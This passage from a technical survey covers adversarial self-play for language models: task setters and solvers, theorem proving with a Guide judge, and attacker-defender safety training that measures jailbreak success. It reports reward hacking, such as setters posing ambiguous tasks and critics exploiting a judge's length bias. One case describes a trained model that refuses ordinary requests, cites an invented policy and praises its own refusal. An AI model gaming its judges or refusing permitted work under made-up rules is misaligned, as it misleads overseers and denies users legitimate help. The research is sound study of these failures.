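| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

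Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language. The gate prevented collapse in Python under every combination of rewards that Pu and colleagues tried with it. Without the gate, even rewards based on execution failed.

The collapse happened in two ways. When agreement determined the solver's reward, its answers became unanimous and wrong within roughly 200 steps. When execution determined the reward, the setter filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. The small language can't produce such ambiguity, and in it, solvers rewarded by execution stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The test in that language had only 150 problems, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. The drop to 18% is clear, but the gains with the gate are less certain.

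Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested could replace the gate, but all their setters earned the most from tasks that the solver never solved. They did not test the *Absolute Zero* rule without a gate. That rule would have removed the reward for completely unpredictable programs, but a program that prints one of two words at random would still have earned a reward, because the solver would succeed about half the time.

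The gate may also not be enough unless the solver's most common answer is usually right. Each AIME problem in the majority-vote experiment had one definite answer, so a filter for ambiguity would have admitted it, but the model still collapsed.

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the invalid tasks through and rewarded the solver for agreeing with the setter's claimed answers. With 5% of invalid tasks let through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%. The collapse didn't show in the average over several kinds of test, which stayed slightly above its starting value.

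Opening the gate later did not help. A model trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak reached 48.1% by step 500, compared with 68.6% under a strict gate throughout. Oddly, this late leak did more harm than a 5% leak from the start, which suggests that results may vary considerably between runs.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster in Python when its setter used true outputs than when the setter used its own claims. The researchers think cleaner tasks make it easier for the solver to agree on wrong answers. In the small language, though, true outputs led to higher final accuracy, 38% compared with 18%.

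A strict gate can leave the solver with too few useful tasks. Late in training, less than 1% of the setter's proposals entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the older tasks. Pu and colleagues blame the difficulty requirement for this shortage and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### A guide for useful theorems

Bailey and colleagues studied much longer training with a reliable adjudicator. Their solver writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The goal is to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each unsolved target, the setter writes a related but simpler theorem, and the solver attempts each one eight times.

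When the setter's reward depended only on the success rate, it learned to write long conclusions with many alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of them, so extra alternatives can make a theorem more confusing without requiring more useful mathematics. The solver had more theorems to practise on but made less progress on the targets.

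The remedy is a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the starting model with a little extra training in how to format its scores. It rates each theorem's relevance from 0 to 5, its complexity from 0 to 4 and its redundancy as 0 or 1:

Guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

The score is automatically 0 if complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The setter earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the algorithm rescales the rewards in the batch. The setter earns nothing for an equally difficult theorem with many unrelated alternatives.

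With the Guide, the setter's theorems stayed similar to the targets in length and form, and the system solved more targets at every stage of training than the version without a Guide. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small given that refitting the main curve to random halves of its data changed its estimate by about 1.1%.

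Showing the setter an unsolved target probably helped more than the Guide did. Without the Guide, training with a setter that saw the targets still did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers also removed the targets from the setter's prompt, the advantage disappeared. Training with a frozen setter that saw the targets also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the setter wrote.

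The complete system's estimated final solve rate was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. After about 200 rounds, and about 1,600 attempts at each target, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. Because the smaller model had many more attempts, this does not mean it had become the better prover.

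The solver's training method also affects the setter. With a group-relative algorithm called CISPO, the solver's attempts became so similar that they usually all succeeded or all failed, which left the setter with almost no reward to learn from. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on successful proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time.

### What execution and proof checking still let through

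Python and Lean prevent the solver from earning a reward just by agreeing with itself, but they do not check whether a task is worth solving. Python's two-run test also misses some unpredictable programs. A program that gives an unusual output once in 100 runs passes the test about 98% of the time. In *Absolute Zero*, the setter can write any description for tasks in which the solver has to reconstruct a program, and a misleading description could make the task harder without making it more instructive.

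Lean accepts a theorem with contradictory assumptions, such as that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, and the solver can then prove any conclusion by finding the contradiction. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. The Guide can lower the score of a trivial theorem, but its rubric has no separate score for contradictory assumptions.

The Guide is a language-model judge, so a setter might learn to exploit it. Bailey and colleagues refined its instructions by reading the theorems from a long test run and adding penalties for the faults they found. They expect a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems. Still, exploiting the Guide would do less damage than exploiting a debate judge. The solver might waste time on poor theorems, but Lean would reject its false proofs.

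## Attackers and defenders in safety training: shared weights and trivial wins

Developers also use two-player training to make language models safer. An attacker writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, a defender learns to respond safely, and a reward model scores the result. Like a task setter, the attacker gains when the other player fails. Both players can win trivially. A defender can refuse every request, including harmless ones, and an attacker can replace the original request with a different one or provoke the defender into producing nonsense.

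### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their system, Self-RedTeam, starts from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. The attacker receives a seed request, which is harmful half the time, and rewrites it to make a harmful request less obviously harmful or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, and both players reason privately before they write.

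A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Rewritten prompt | Response | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
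| Harmful | Safe answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite of this total. It also gains or loses points for its formatting and for its faithfulness to the seed.

If half the prompts are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, and one that always responds correctly averages 2. But if the attacker disguises its prompts so well that the defender can't tell which are harmful, refusing everything becomes the better choice, because answering everything averages 0.

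Self-play led to more varied attacks. By a measure of similarity in meaning, they were 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, which gradually settled on a few patterns. The defender also became harder to fool on WildJailbreak, a benchmark from the same collection as the seeds:

| Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
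| None | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Defender only, with chat examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play, with chat examples | 24.0% | 80.6% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

The chat examples are ordinary conversations that the researchers added to preserve the model's general abilities. The researchers report a 65.5% improvement in robustness, which matches the drop from 69.5% to 24.0%, but only the model with the 24.0% rate trained on chat examples. Self-play reduces successful attacks by 44% when both models train on chat examples and by 23% when neither does. Self-play also makes the defender refuse more harmless prompts. The model in the bottom row comes closest to the trivial solution, since it blocks nearly all attacks but refuses more than half of the harmless prompts.

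Liu and colleagues say that the method has little effect on general capabilities, and scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same. But the model trained with self-play and chat examples scored 59.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, down from 73.8% before training.

### Equilibria in which the defender refuses everything

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof uses a simpler reward between −1 and 1, which is negative for unsafe responses and 0 for a refusal. The defender can always get 0 by refusing, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender a negative average reward, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

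This guarantee depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model labels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the defender can keep giving such answers at equilibrium. Training may also never reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect one is hard to achieve.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the average response to a prompt. Suppose the attacker never sends a certain prompt. If it did, the defender would answer safely and helpfully nine times in ten, earning 0.5 points, and harmfully once in ten, earning −1. The average is 0.35, so a Nash equilibrium allows this. Wen and colleagues instead aim for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every response it might give then has a reward of at least 0. Such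 an equilibrium is generally too hard to compute for large language models, they note, so their training only approximates it.

Neither guarantee covers usefulness. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender that always refuses can be part of a Nash equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer earns more than 0, the defender can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else, can also be part of an equilibrium. The attacker again does best against it by sending only malicious prompts. Both equilibria are worth 0, so the rewards don't show which defender the training has produced.

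The objection applies more strongly to the theorem than to the training. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their analysis, but half the seeds are harmless, and the attacker loses points if it turns them into harmful requests. As long as the attacker keeps sending recognisable harmless prompts, a defender that refuses them all gives up reward. The bottom row of the results table shows that a defender can still refuse far too much.

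### When one player's update moves the other

La Malfa and colleagues also object to the shared weights. As in debate training, updates for one role can interfere with the other. For a small defender update, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

η × (g_A · g_D)

where η is the learning rate, and g_A and g_D are the gradients of the attacker's and defender's objectives. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the update weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that such collisions leave both roles in a mediocre compromise, so the attacker stops putting pressure on the defender.

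They also argue that the model learns to avoid attacks it already resists instead of finding stronger ones. But an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail. The case against sharing weights therefore depends on how strongly the two gradients conflict, which the formula alone doesn't determine. Liu and colleagues mention that their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful prompts, which suggests some conflict. They describe the refusals as an emergent safety feature, but the defender's training may also have been making the attacker less useful.

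The remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones. The defender's updates can then affect the attacker only by making its task harder. The rewards are the same as in Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues compared the two methods on three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model size | Attacks that succeeded: untrained | Self-RedTeam | ABS | Reasoning score: untrained | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
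|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% | 67.1% | 73.8% |
| 7 billion | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 85.0% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| 14 billion | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 87.4% |

The attack figures are for WildJailbreak. With the smallest model, ABS did better than Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of refusing harmful requests. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each method did better on three and they tied on one. With the largest, Self-RedTeam did better on five. It is also unclear whether ABS makes the 7-billion-parameter model more willing than Self-RedTeam does to answer harmless prompts, because two tables in the paper give different ABS scores for the same test, 88.4% and 91.5%, and Self-RedTeam's score of 88.8% falls between them.

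The evidence for a stronger attacker is better. La Malfa and colleagues had each method's attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests and sent the results to the untrained Qwen model. The ABS attackers succeeded 35% of the time with the 3-billion-parameter model and 24% with the 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam. Against the other method's defender, the ABS attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and the Self-RedTeam attackers 6% at both sizes, but these figures also reflect differences between the defenders.

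The two methods also train different numbers of weights: Self-RedTeam updates every weight, while the ABS adapters contain only about 1% to 3% as many weights as the base model. Training fewer weights could explain why ABS preserved reasoning better in the small model, even if the attacker and defender roles do not conflict. Training a single adapter in both roles would help separate the two explanations.

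### Keeping attacks faithful and varied

An attacker that ignores its seed can win without finding an important weakness in the defence. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, the attacker trained against a fixed defender stayed faithful to its seeds only about half the time. Making every prompt harmful would produce the same rate, since half the seeds were already harmful.

The rewards make this strategy attractive because the faithfulness penalty is too small to outweigh the gain from winning. Suppose that every part of the reward is worth 1 point and the defender answers everything. If the attacker faithfully rewrites a harmless seed, it gets −2 from the game and +1 for faithfulness, a total of −1. If it turns the seed into a harmful request, it gets +2 from the game and −1 for unfaithfulness, a total of +1.

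Self-RedTeam's faithfulness check is also loose, because it only tests whether the seed and the prompt are both harmful or both harmless. An attacker can replace one harmful topic with another without losing points. This may have helped the attacker trained against a fixed opponent keep writing similar prompts for very different seeds.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, address repetition by rewarding diversity directly. Their attacker and defender are separate models, and the attacker tries to minimise

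r(x, y) − R_div(x)

where r is the safety score of response y to prompt x, and R_div is higher when the prompt differs from earlier ones. R_div averages two measures. One compares sequences of one to five words or word pieces, and the other compares meaning, using numerical representations of whole prompts. An attacker that merely rephrases an old prompt may do well on the first measure but not on the second.

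Zheng and colleagues show the effect of leaving out such a term, using a simplified version that rewards an even spread of prompts. Suppose the defender's average safety score is 0.20 on one prompt and 0.25 on another. Without the variety term, the attacker does best by always sending the first prompt. With the term weighted at 0.1, the attacker's best mixture is 62% of the first prompt and 38% of the second, so the defender keeps practising on both.

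Variety alone doesn't make attacks useful, because harmless prompts can be varied too. Wen and colleagues therefore prefer to judge an attacker by how defenders perform against it.

Zheng and colleagues also use a KL penalty to limit how far each player moves from its previous version in one round. This slows the players without tying them to their starting points. In theory, the players' average strategies over T rounds come within a distance proportional to 1/√T of equilibrium, so reducing the distance tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. The practical system uses the final versions instead of the averages, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

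### Separate models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and defender and don't treat their goals as exact opposites. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the defender for helping with harmless requests and for deflecting harmful ones by offering safe, related information. A flat refusal counts as poor deflection, so the defender gains less by refusing everything.

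If the attacker received the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps nor deflects. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one, so gibberish earns the attacker nothing.

The judge compares outputs in pairs rather than scoring them separately. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two responses to each. The judge picks the better response to each prompt, then compares the two winners to decide which prompt was the better attack. A prompt that is faithful to the seed's request always beats one that isn't, and if both are unfaithful, the system ignores the seed. Unlike in Self-RedTeam, the attacker therefore can't make up for changing the request by winning more convincingly.

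KL penalties relative to each player's original model help keep the attacks in readable language. AdvGame also steadies training by generating prompts and responses with a running average of each player's weights.

The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN measure successful attacks, so lower is better. Arena-Hard measures the quality of general answers. Each of the last three rows shows the full system with one feature removed.

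| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame with GRPO and single scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores responses separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
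| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

The full system's large safety advantage over Self-RedTeam doesn't come mainly from refusing more, since it answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, slightly fewer than Self-RedTeam's 98.4%. The GRPO version, which Paulus and colleagues call the closest to Self-RedTeam, also has separate weights and swapped goals, but its advantage is much smaller. Pairwise judging and the running average seem to account for much of the rest of the full system's advantage. Training the attacker mattered less than either.

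The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more mixed. AdvGame allowed fewer successful attacks than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench (7.4% vs. 14.9%) but more on DAN (42.0% vs. 32.3%). AdvGame scored 41.0 on Arena-Hard, and Self-RedTeam scored 13.6. Both methods made the model refuse many more harmless WildJailbreak prompts. It answered only 69.9% of them with AdvGame and 72.8% with Self-RedTeam. The GRPO version blocked almost every attack but answered just 45.6% of harmless prompts. Evidently, a model trained with separate weights and swapped goals can still refuse too often.

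Paulus and colleagues also tested defenders against attacks that adapt to each model. On Qwen, PAIR, which uses a language model to refine readable prompts, succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which can produce unreadable strings and succeeded 25.3% and 23.4% of the time, respectively. This weakness is partly due to the constraint on the attacker, because the researchers deliberately focus on readable attacks.

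### Preparing the attacker first

Wen and colleagues also use separate models but keep the game almost zero-sum. They first train the attacker on examples of rewritten requests, each with the reasoning behind it, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. They then alternate between training the attacker and the defender, freezing one while the other trains.

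With Qwen2.5-7B, this preparation and the attacker's later training changed the balance between safety and usefulness:

| Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Defender alone, no rewritten prompts | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Prepared attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Unprepared attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

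These figures are again for WildJailbreak. The full method let more attacks through than any reduced version but answered harmless prompts most often. In AdvGame, by contrast, training the attacker made the defender safer. A learning attacker's misleading harmless prompts may therefore be as useful as its harmful ones.

MAGIC has no reward for faithfulness, and its refusal reward depends on whether the seed prompt was harmful, not whether the rewritten prompt is. The attacker could exploit this by turning a harmful seed into a harmless question. A helpful answer would then earn the defender 1 − 1 = 0 points, while a refusal would earn 2. The attacker would gain from a useless rewrite, and the defender would learn to refuse harmless questions. The defender answered a high proportion of harmless prompts, which suggests that this was not widespread.

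Self-RedTeam let through 44.2% of the harmful prompts in the same evaluation and answered 98.0% of the harmless ones. But the judge was Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied MAGIC's rewards, so MAGIC may have had an advantage. MAGIC's lead was smaller when GPT-4o judged HarmBench, where 13.4% of unmodified requests succeeded against MAGIC and 19.4% against Self-RedTeam.

### Shared or separate weights

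Even if gradients don't conflict, using separate models lets each player start from a suitable one. In its Llama experiments, AdvGame pairs a safety-trained defender with an attacker whose refusal behavior has been removed. A shared model has to write attacks without refusing, so Self-RedTeam's Llama defender starts without its safety training.

A shared model also keeps its attacking skills when developers release it as a defender. Liu and colleagues consider the risk minimal because the defence succeeds so often and developers can keep the attacker's instructions private. Paulus and colleagues argue that any model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. If the two roles have separate weights, developers can release the defender alone.

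As in debate training, the main drawback is the extra memory, but adapters avoid most of it. The largest ABS configuration adds about 250 million parameters to a 14-billion-parameter model and trains in five hours on three H200 GPUs. But adapter training sometimes collapsed, leaving models that produced nonsense such as long runs of exclamation marks, and larger models needed careful tuning.

None of these comparisons with Self-RedTeam isolates the effect of sharing weights:

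| System | Weights | What else differs from Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | Frozen base, two adapters | Far fewer trainable weights |
| AdvGame | Two full models | Swapped goals, a larger judge, pairwise comparisons, a stricter faithfulness rule and a running average |
| MAGIC | Two full models | A prepared attacker, a different reward model and training in turns |

The attackers' results against the untrained Qwen model are the best evidence for separate weights, but the adapters may have contributed to those results. A more direct test would train two full copies of the same model with Self-RedTeam's rewards, classifier and algorithm. If the attacker stayed stronger and the defender became safer without refusing more harmless prompts, the improvement would probably be due to the separate weights.

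## Choosing, tuning and checking a constraint

In all seven cases, developers had to stop one player from winning in ways that taught the other nothing. The source of the advantage and the remedy varied from case to case.

| Case | Adjudicator | Who had the advantage, and why | What developers constrained | How they set the level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a word limit | Frozen judge | Critic: it answers a finished solution, and the judge favours long text | Length of critiques, learning rate | Tried three limits, with a soft penalty | Little room to explain subtle errors, slower training |
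| Debate without a tight limit | Frozen judge | Critic: it speaks last and loses nothing by bluffing | Length of all texts | One cap for both sides | Less private reasoning, and the critic still fooled the judge |
| Provers and verifiers | Retrained verifier | Prover: it is larger and searches for the verifier's mistakes | Relative size, rewards for each role | Compared sizes across four orders of magnitude | Known answers, some lost accuracy |
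| Image generators | Discriminator that keeps learning | Discriminator: it separates real from generated images too easily | Steepness, information, learning rates | Searches, or multipliers that follow a target | Extra tuning, and worse images if the discriminator is too weak |
| Robots and video games | Program | Varies: too much force, or a fault in the simulator | Force, time, space, choice of opponents | Mostly by hand; opponents by win rate | No practice beyond the limit, and opponents can exploit it |
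| Task setters and solvers | Program or majority vote | Setter: it can pose impossible or ambiguous tasks | Setter's reward, entry to the training pool | Cut-offs on the solver's success rate, test runs | Few new tasks late in training |
| Attackers and defenders | Frozen classifier or judge | Either: one can refuse everything, the other can change the request | Rewards for refusal and faithfulness, shared weights | Fixed reward rules | Refusals of harmless requests, extra memory |

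### Frozen, retrained and programmed adjudicators

What a constraint has to achieve depends most on the type of judge. A frozen judge has the same weaknesses throughout training, so an exploit keeps working, and the constraint has to keep the players away from those weaknesses for the whole run. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, players will hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

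A judge that is retrained can correct its mistakes, so the constraint only has to keep the players close enough in ability for the retraining to catch up. Retraining needs correct labels, however. A program that trains an image generator can label the images automatically because it knows which ones were generated, but a prover-verifier game needs problems with known answers.

When a program judges the game, it does not favor long or emphatic text, and a developer can repair a faulty rule once someone notices it. Constraints in these games mostly control difficulty, such as how hard an adversary can push a robot. A majority vote is closer to a judge that trains on its own mistakes than to a program, even though it only counts answers.

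The same constraint can therefore work in one game and fail in another. Slowing a discriminator's learning gives the generator time to catch up. But when a frozen judge decides the outcome, slowing the critic may only delay the exploit, because the generator can't correct the judge no matter how much time it has.

### Finding the source of the advantage

Before choosing a constraint, a developer needs to know why one player is winning. The likely causes are turn order, differences in information or capacity, and the judge's biases. Replaying some games with one of these changed can help separate them, and takes much less compute than another training run.

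| Suspected source | What to change in the replay | Result that would support it | Constraint that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn order | Give the other player the last word | The advantage moves with the last turn | A rebuttal, or a ban on new claims in closing statements |
| Information | Hide what only the winner can see | The lead shrinks | Equal access, or a limit on what the winner sees |
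| Capacity | Use a smaller or earlier version of the winner | The lead shrinks, and the verdicts were accurate all along | Weaker opponents, or a pause in the winner's training |
| Adjudicator bias | Lengthen or shorten the winner's text without changing its argument | The verdicts change | A limit on that feature, or a better adjudicator |

Two sources of imbalance can work together, as turn order and the judge's preference for long text did in the debate training of Kenton and colleagues. In such cases, addressing one source may be enough. With a word limit and the standard judge, adding a rebuttal brought no further benefit.

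If several constraints would address the same source of unfair advantage, the best choice is usually the one that hinders an honest player least. Suppose a critic wins by inventing quotations. A program that checks each quotation against the solution doesn't restrict an honest critic, while a word limit leaves an honest critic less room to explain and barely hinders a dishonest one. A developer can estimate how much each constraint hinders honest critics by applying it to a set of valid critiques and counting how many still persuade the judge.

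The effect of a constraint also depends on which player it restricts. Kenton and colleagues restricted the solution itself by making the generator write in short numbered steps, and accuracy fell. A limit on the critic instead restricts text that developers discard after training.

### An invented judge with a length bias

Once a developer has chosen a constraint, its level can still be too tight or too loose. The following judge is invented, but it shows both errors. Let p be the probability that the judge rejects a solution after reading a critique of w words. The log-odds of rejection, log(p / (1 − p)), are

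−2 + 4f × min(1, w/80) + 0.01w

where f is 1 if the solution is flawed and 0 if it is correct. The middle term is the effect of a valid objection, which becomes more convincing until the critic has fully explained it at 80 words. The last term is pure length bias, which helps the critic whether or not the solution is flawed.

For a correct solution and an 80-word critique, the log-odds of rejection are −2 + 0.8 = −1.2, so the judge rejects the solution with probability 1 / (1 + e¹·²) = 0.23. For a flawed solution, the log-odds are 2.8 and the probability is 0.94. Every extra word helps the critic, so it always writes up to the limit.

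| Word limit | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17% | 60% | 0.43 |
| 80 | 23% | 94% | 0.71 |
| 150 | 38% | 97% | 0.59 |
| 600 | 98% | almost 100% | 0.02 |

The generator learns from the gap between how often the judge accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts flawed ones, so that gap is the number to watch when setting the critic's word limit. At 40 words, the critic can explain only half of its objection, and the judge accepts 40% of the flawed solutions. At 600 words, the judge rejects nearly everything, so the generator gains almost nothing by being right. Raising the limit from 80 to 150 words makes the judge reject 3 more of every 100 flawed solutions, but also 15 more of every 100 correct ones.

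Here, halving the best limit from 80 words to 40 lowers the gap by 0.28, while doubling it to 160 lowers the gap by only 0.14. Real flaws also differ in how much explanation they need, so no single limit will suit them all.

### Four ways to set the level

The simplest method is a sweep, in which the developer trains with several fixed limits and compares the results. Each limit needs its own run, because a critic that hasn't trained against the judge may not yet exploit its bias. The results can also be hard to interpret. With the invented judge, limits of 50, 100 and 150 words give gaps of 0.55, 0.68 and 0.59, and differences of that size might not be clear in the generator's final accuracy.

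A soft penalty lets the critic exceed the limit at a price. If L is the limit, λ is the penalty per extra word and P(w) is the probability of rejection after w words, breaking the limit pays whenever some longer critique satisfies

P(w) − P(L) > λ × (w − L)

The penalty for exceeding a word limit must outweigh the gain from large violations as well as from the first extra word. With a limit of 80 words and a correct solution, the first extra word raises the invented judge's probability of rejection by about 0.0018, so a penalty of 0.002 per extra word is enough to deter it. But the effect of each further word grows before it shrinks. A critique of 296 words raises the probability by 0.49, while the penalty is only 0.43. Because the critic loses reward on a small violation but gains it on a large one, it might respect the limit for a long time and then abandon it.

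Length bias alone raises the probability by at most 0.01/4 = 0.0025 per word, so a penalty of at least 0.0025 per word removes the incentive to pad.

| Penalty per word, λ | Critic's best length, correct solution | Critic's best length, flawed solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 406 words | 80 words | 0.06 |
| 0.002 | 296 words | 80 words | 0.22 |
| 0.0025 | 80 words | 80 words | 0.71 |

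When the penalty is too low, the critic exceeds the word limit only for correct solutions, where the extra words do harm. Against flawed solutions, it already wins 94% of the time with 80 words, so it has little to gain from writing more.

A soft penalty can also do better than any fixed limit. Suppose the critic can write 40 words freely and λ is 0.0025 for each word after that. Against a correct solution, the critic stops at 40 words. Against a flawed one, it continues to 80, because finishing a valid explanation gains it more than the 0.1 penalty for the extra words. The gap rises to 0.77. This works only if a valid explanation persuades the judge more per word than padding does, which could be false if the critic bluffs fluently.

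These calculations use average rewards, but when every critique in a group wins all the votes, even a tiny penalty can determine which ones training favours.

A multiplier adjusts the penalty automatically to hold some measured quantity near a target. Developers of image generators use this method for information limits. If the target is the critic's average length, the critic can write 200 words on a difficult case and fewer on others. The developer still has to choose the target. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejects would be a more direct target, but measuring it requires labels. Labels come automatically in image generation, so the multiplier can change every few updates. A multiplier that changed that often in debate would mostly follow noise, because labels there are scarce.

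A schedule changes the constraint at times fixed in advance, for example by starting with a tight word limit and loosening it later. Guan and Hou warn that incentives at a game's equilibrium don't reliably carry over to what models learn, so a schedule that looks right in theory still needs a trial run. Relaxing a constraint once training looks stable can be risky. When Pu and colleagues let a few invalid tasks through after 150 steps of strict filtering, their solver was far less accurate than one trained with a strict filter throughout.

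### Why a 50% win rate can mislead

The critic's fair win rate depends on how many solutions are correct, so it isn't necessarily 50%. A 50% target is tempting because the win rate is easy to measure without labels. The next table shows which word limit would produce an even score with the invented judge.

| Solutions that are correct | Limit that gives 50% wins | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions rejected |
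|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 words | 17% | 64% |
| 70% | 117 words | 30% | 96% |
| 90% | 179 words | 45% | 98% |

If the generator starts out weak, keeping the critic's win rate at 50% requires a limit that blocks many valid objections. As the generator improves, the critic should win less often, so a developer who insists on 50% has to keep loosening the limit. By the time 90% of the solutions are correct, the judge rejects almost half of the correct ones, even though the win rate is still 50%.

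Cross-play can't show whether the judge is still reliable, because the same judge decides those games. To check that, the developer needs solutions whose correctness is known from another source.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. With 200 labelled solutions, 140 of them correct, a developer could measure a 23% rejection rate for correct solutions to within about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the judge becoming much harsher, but not to choose between limits of 80 and 90 words. Kenton and colleagues add up the four kinds of verdict over a window of training steps before calculating the judge's MCC, which gives a steadier result than averaging the MCC from each step. The solutions and critiques have to come from the current players, because a judge that was accurate with an earlier critic may fail with the current one.

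### Monitoring without known answers

Many of the tasks developers want to use debate for have no answer key. One substitute is to let a model assess its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training on these assessments fails because a model's opinion of an answer does not track correctness when the model has no reference to compare it with.

A stronger judge that takes no part in training is a better check, but it can fail too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the held-out judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then used each small judge to reward a model that had no opponent. Some small judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in a way they had learned from the large judge's reasoning.

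With the small judges that scored immediately, the models eventually earned nearly the maximum reward, while the held-out large judge's scores for the same models fell, revealing the exploitation. Increasing the small judge's size delayed this but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

With reasoning judges, the large judge's scores also rose, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B. In every one, the model refused an ordinary request, cited an invented policy prohibiting it, and then praised its own refusal. The scores alone would have suggested that training was going well. The researchers rewrote the large judge's instructions to target the trick, but it still scored these outputs highly. GPT-4.1, an outside judge, preferred this model's creative writing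 to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

The held-out judge was more useful when the training judge had not learned from its reasoning. Models trained with such judges earned high rewards in training but not from the large held-out judge, so the exploit was visible again. This suggests choosing a held-out judge whose mistakes are likely to differ from the training judge's. However, GPT-4.1's failure shows that a different developer and question format do not guarantee this.

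A developer can also plant an error in one step of a verified solution and test the current critic and judge on both versions, since the developer knows the right verdict on that step. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a trained generator makes, so good results on this test are weaker evidence than bad ones.

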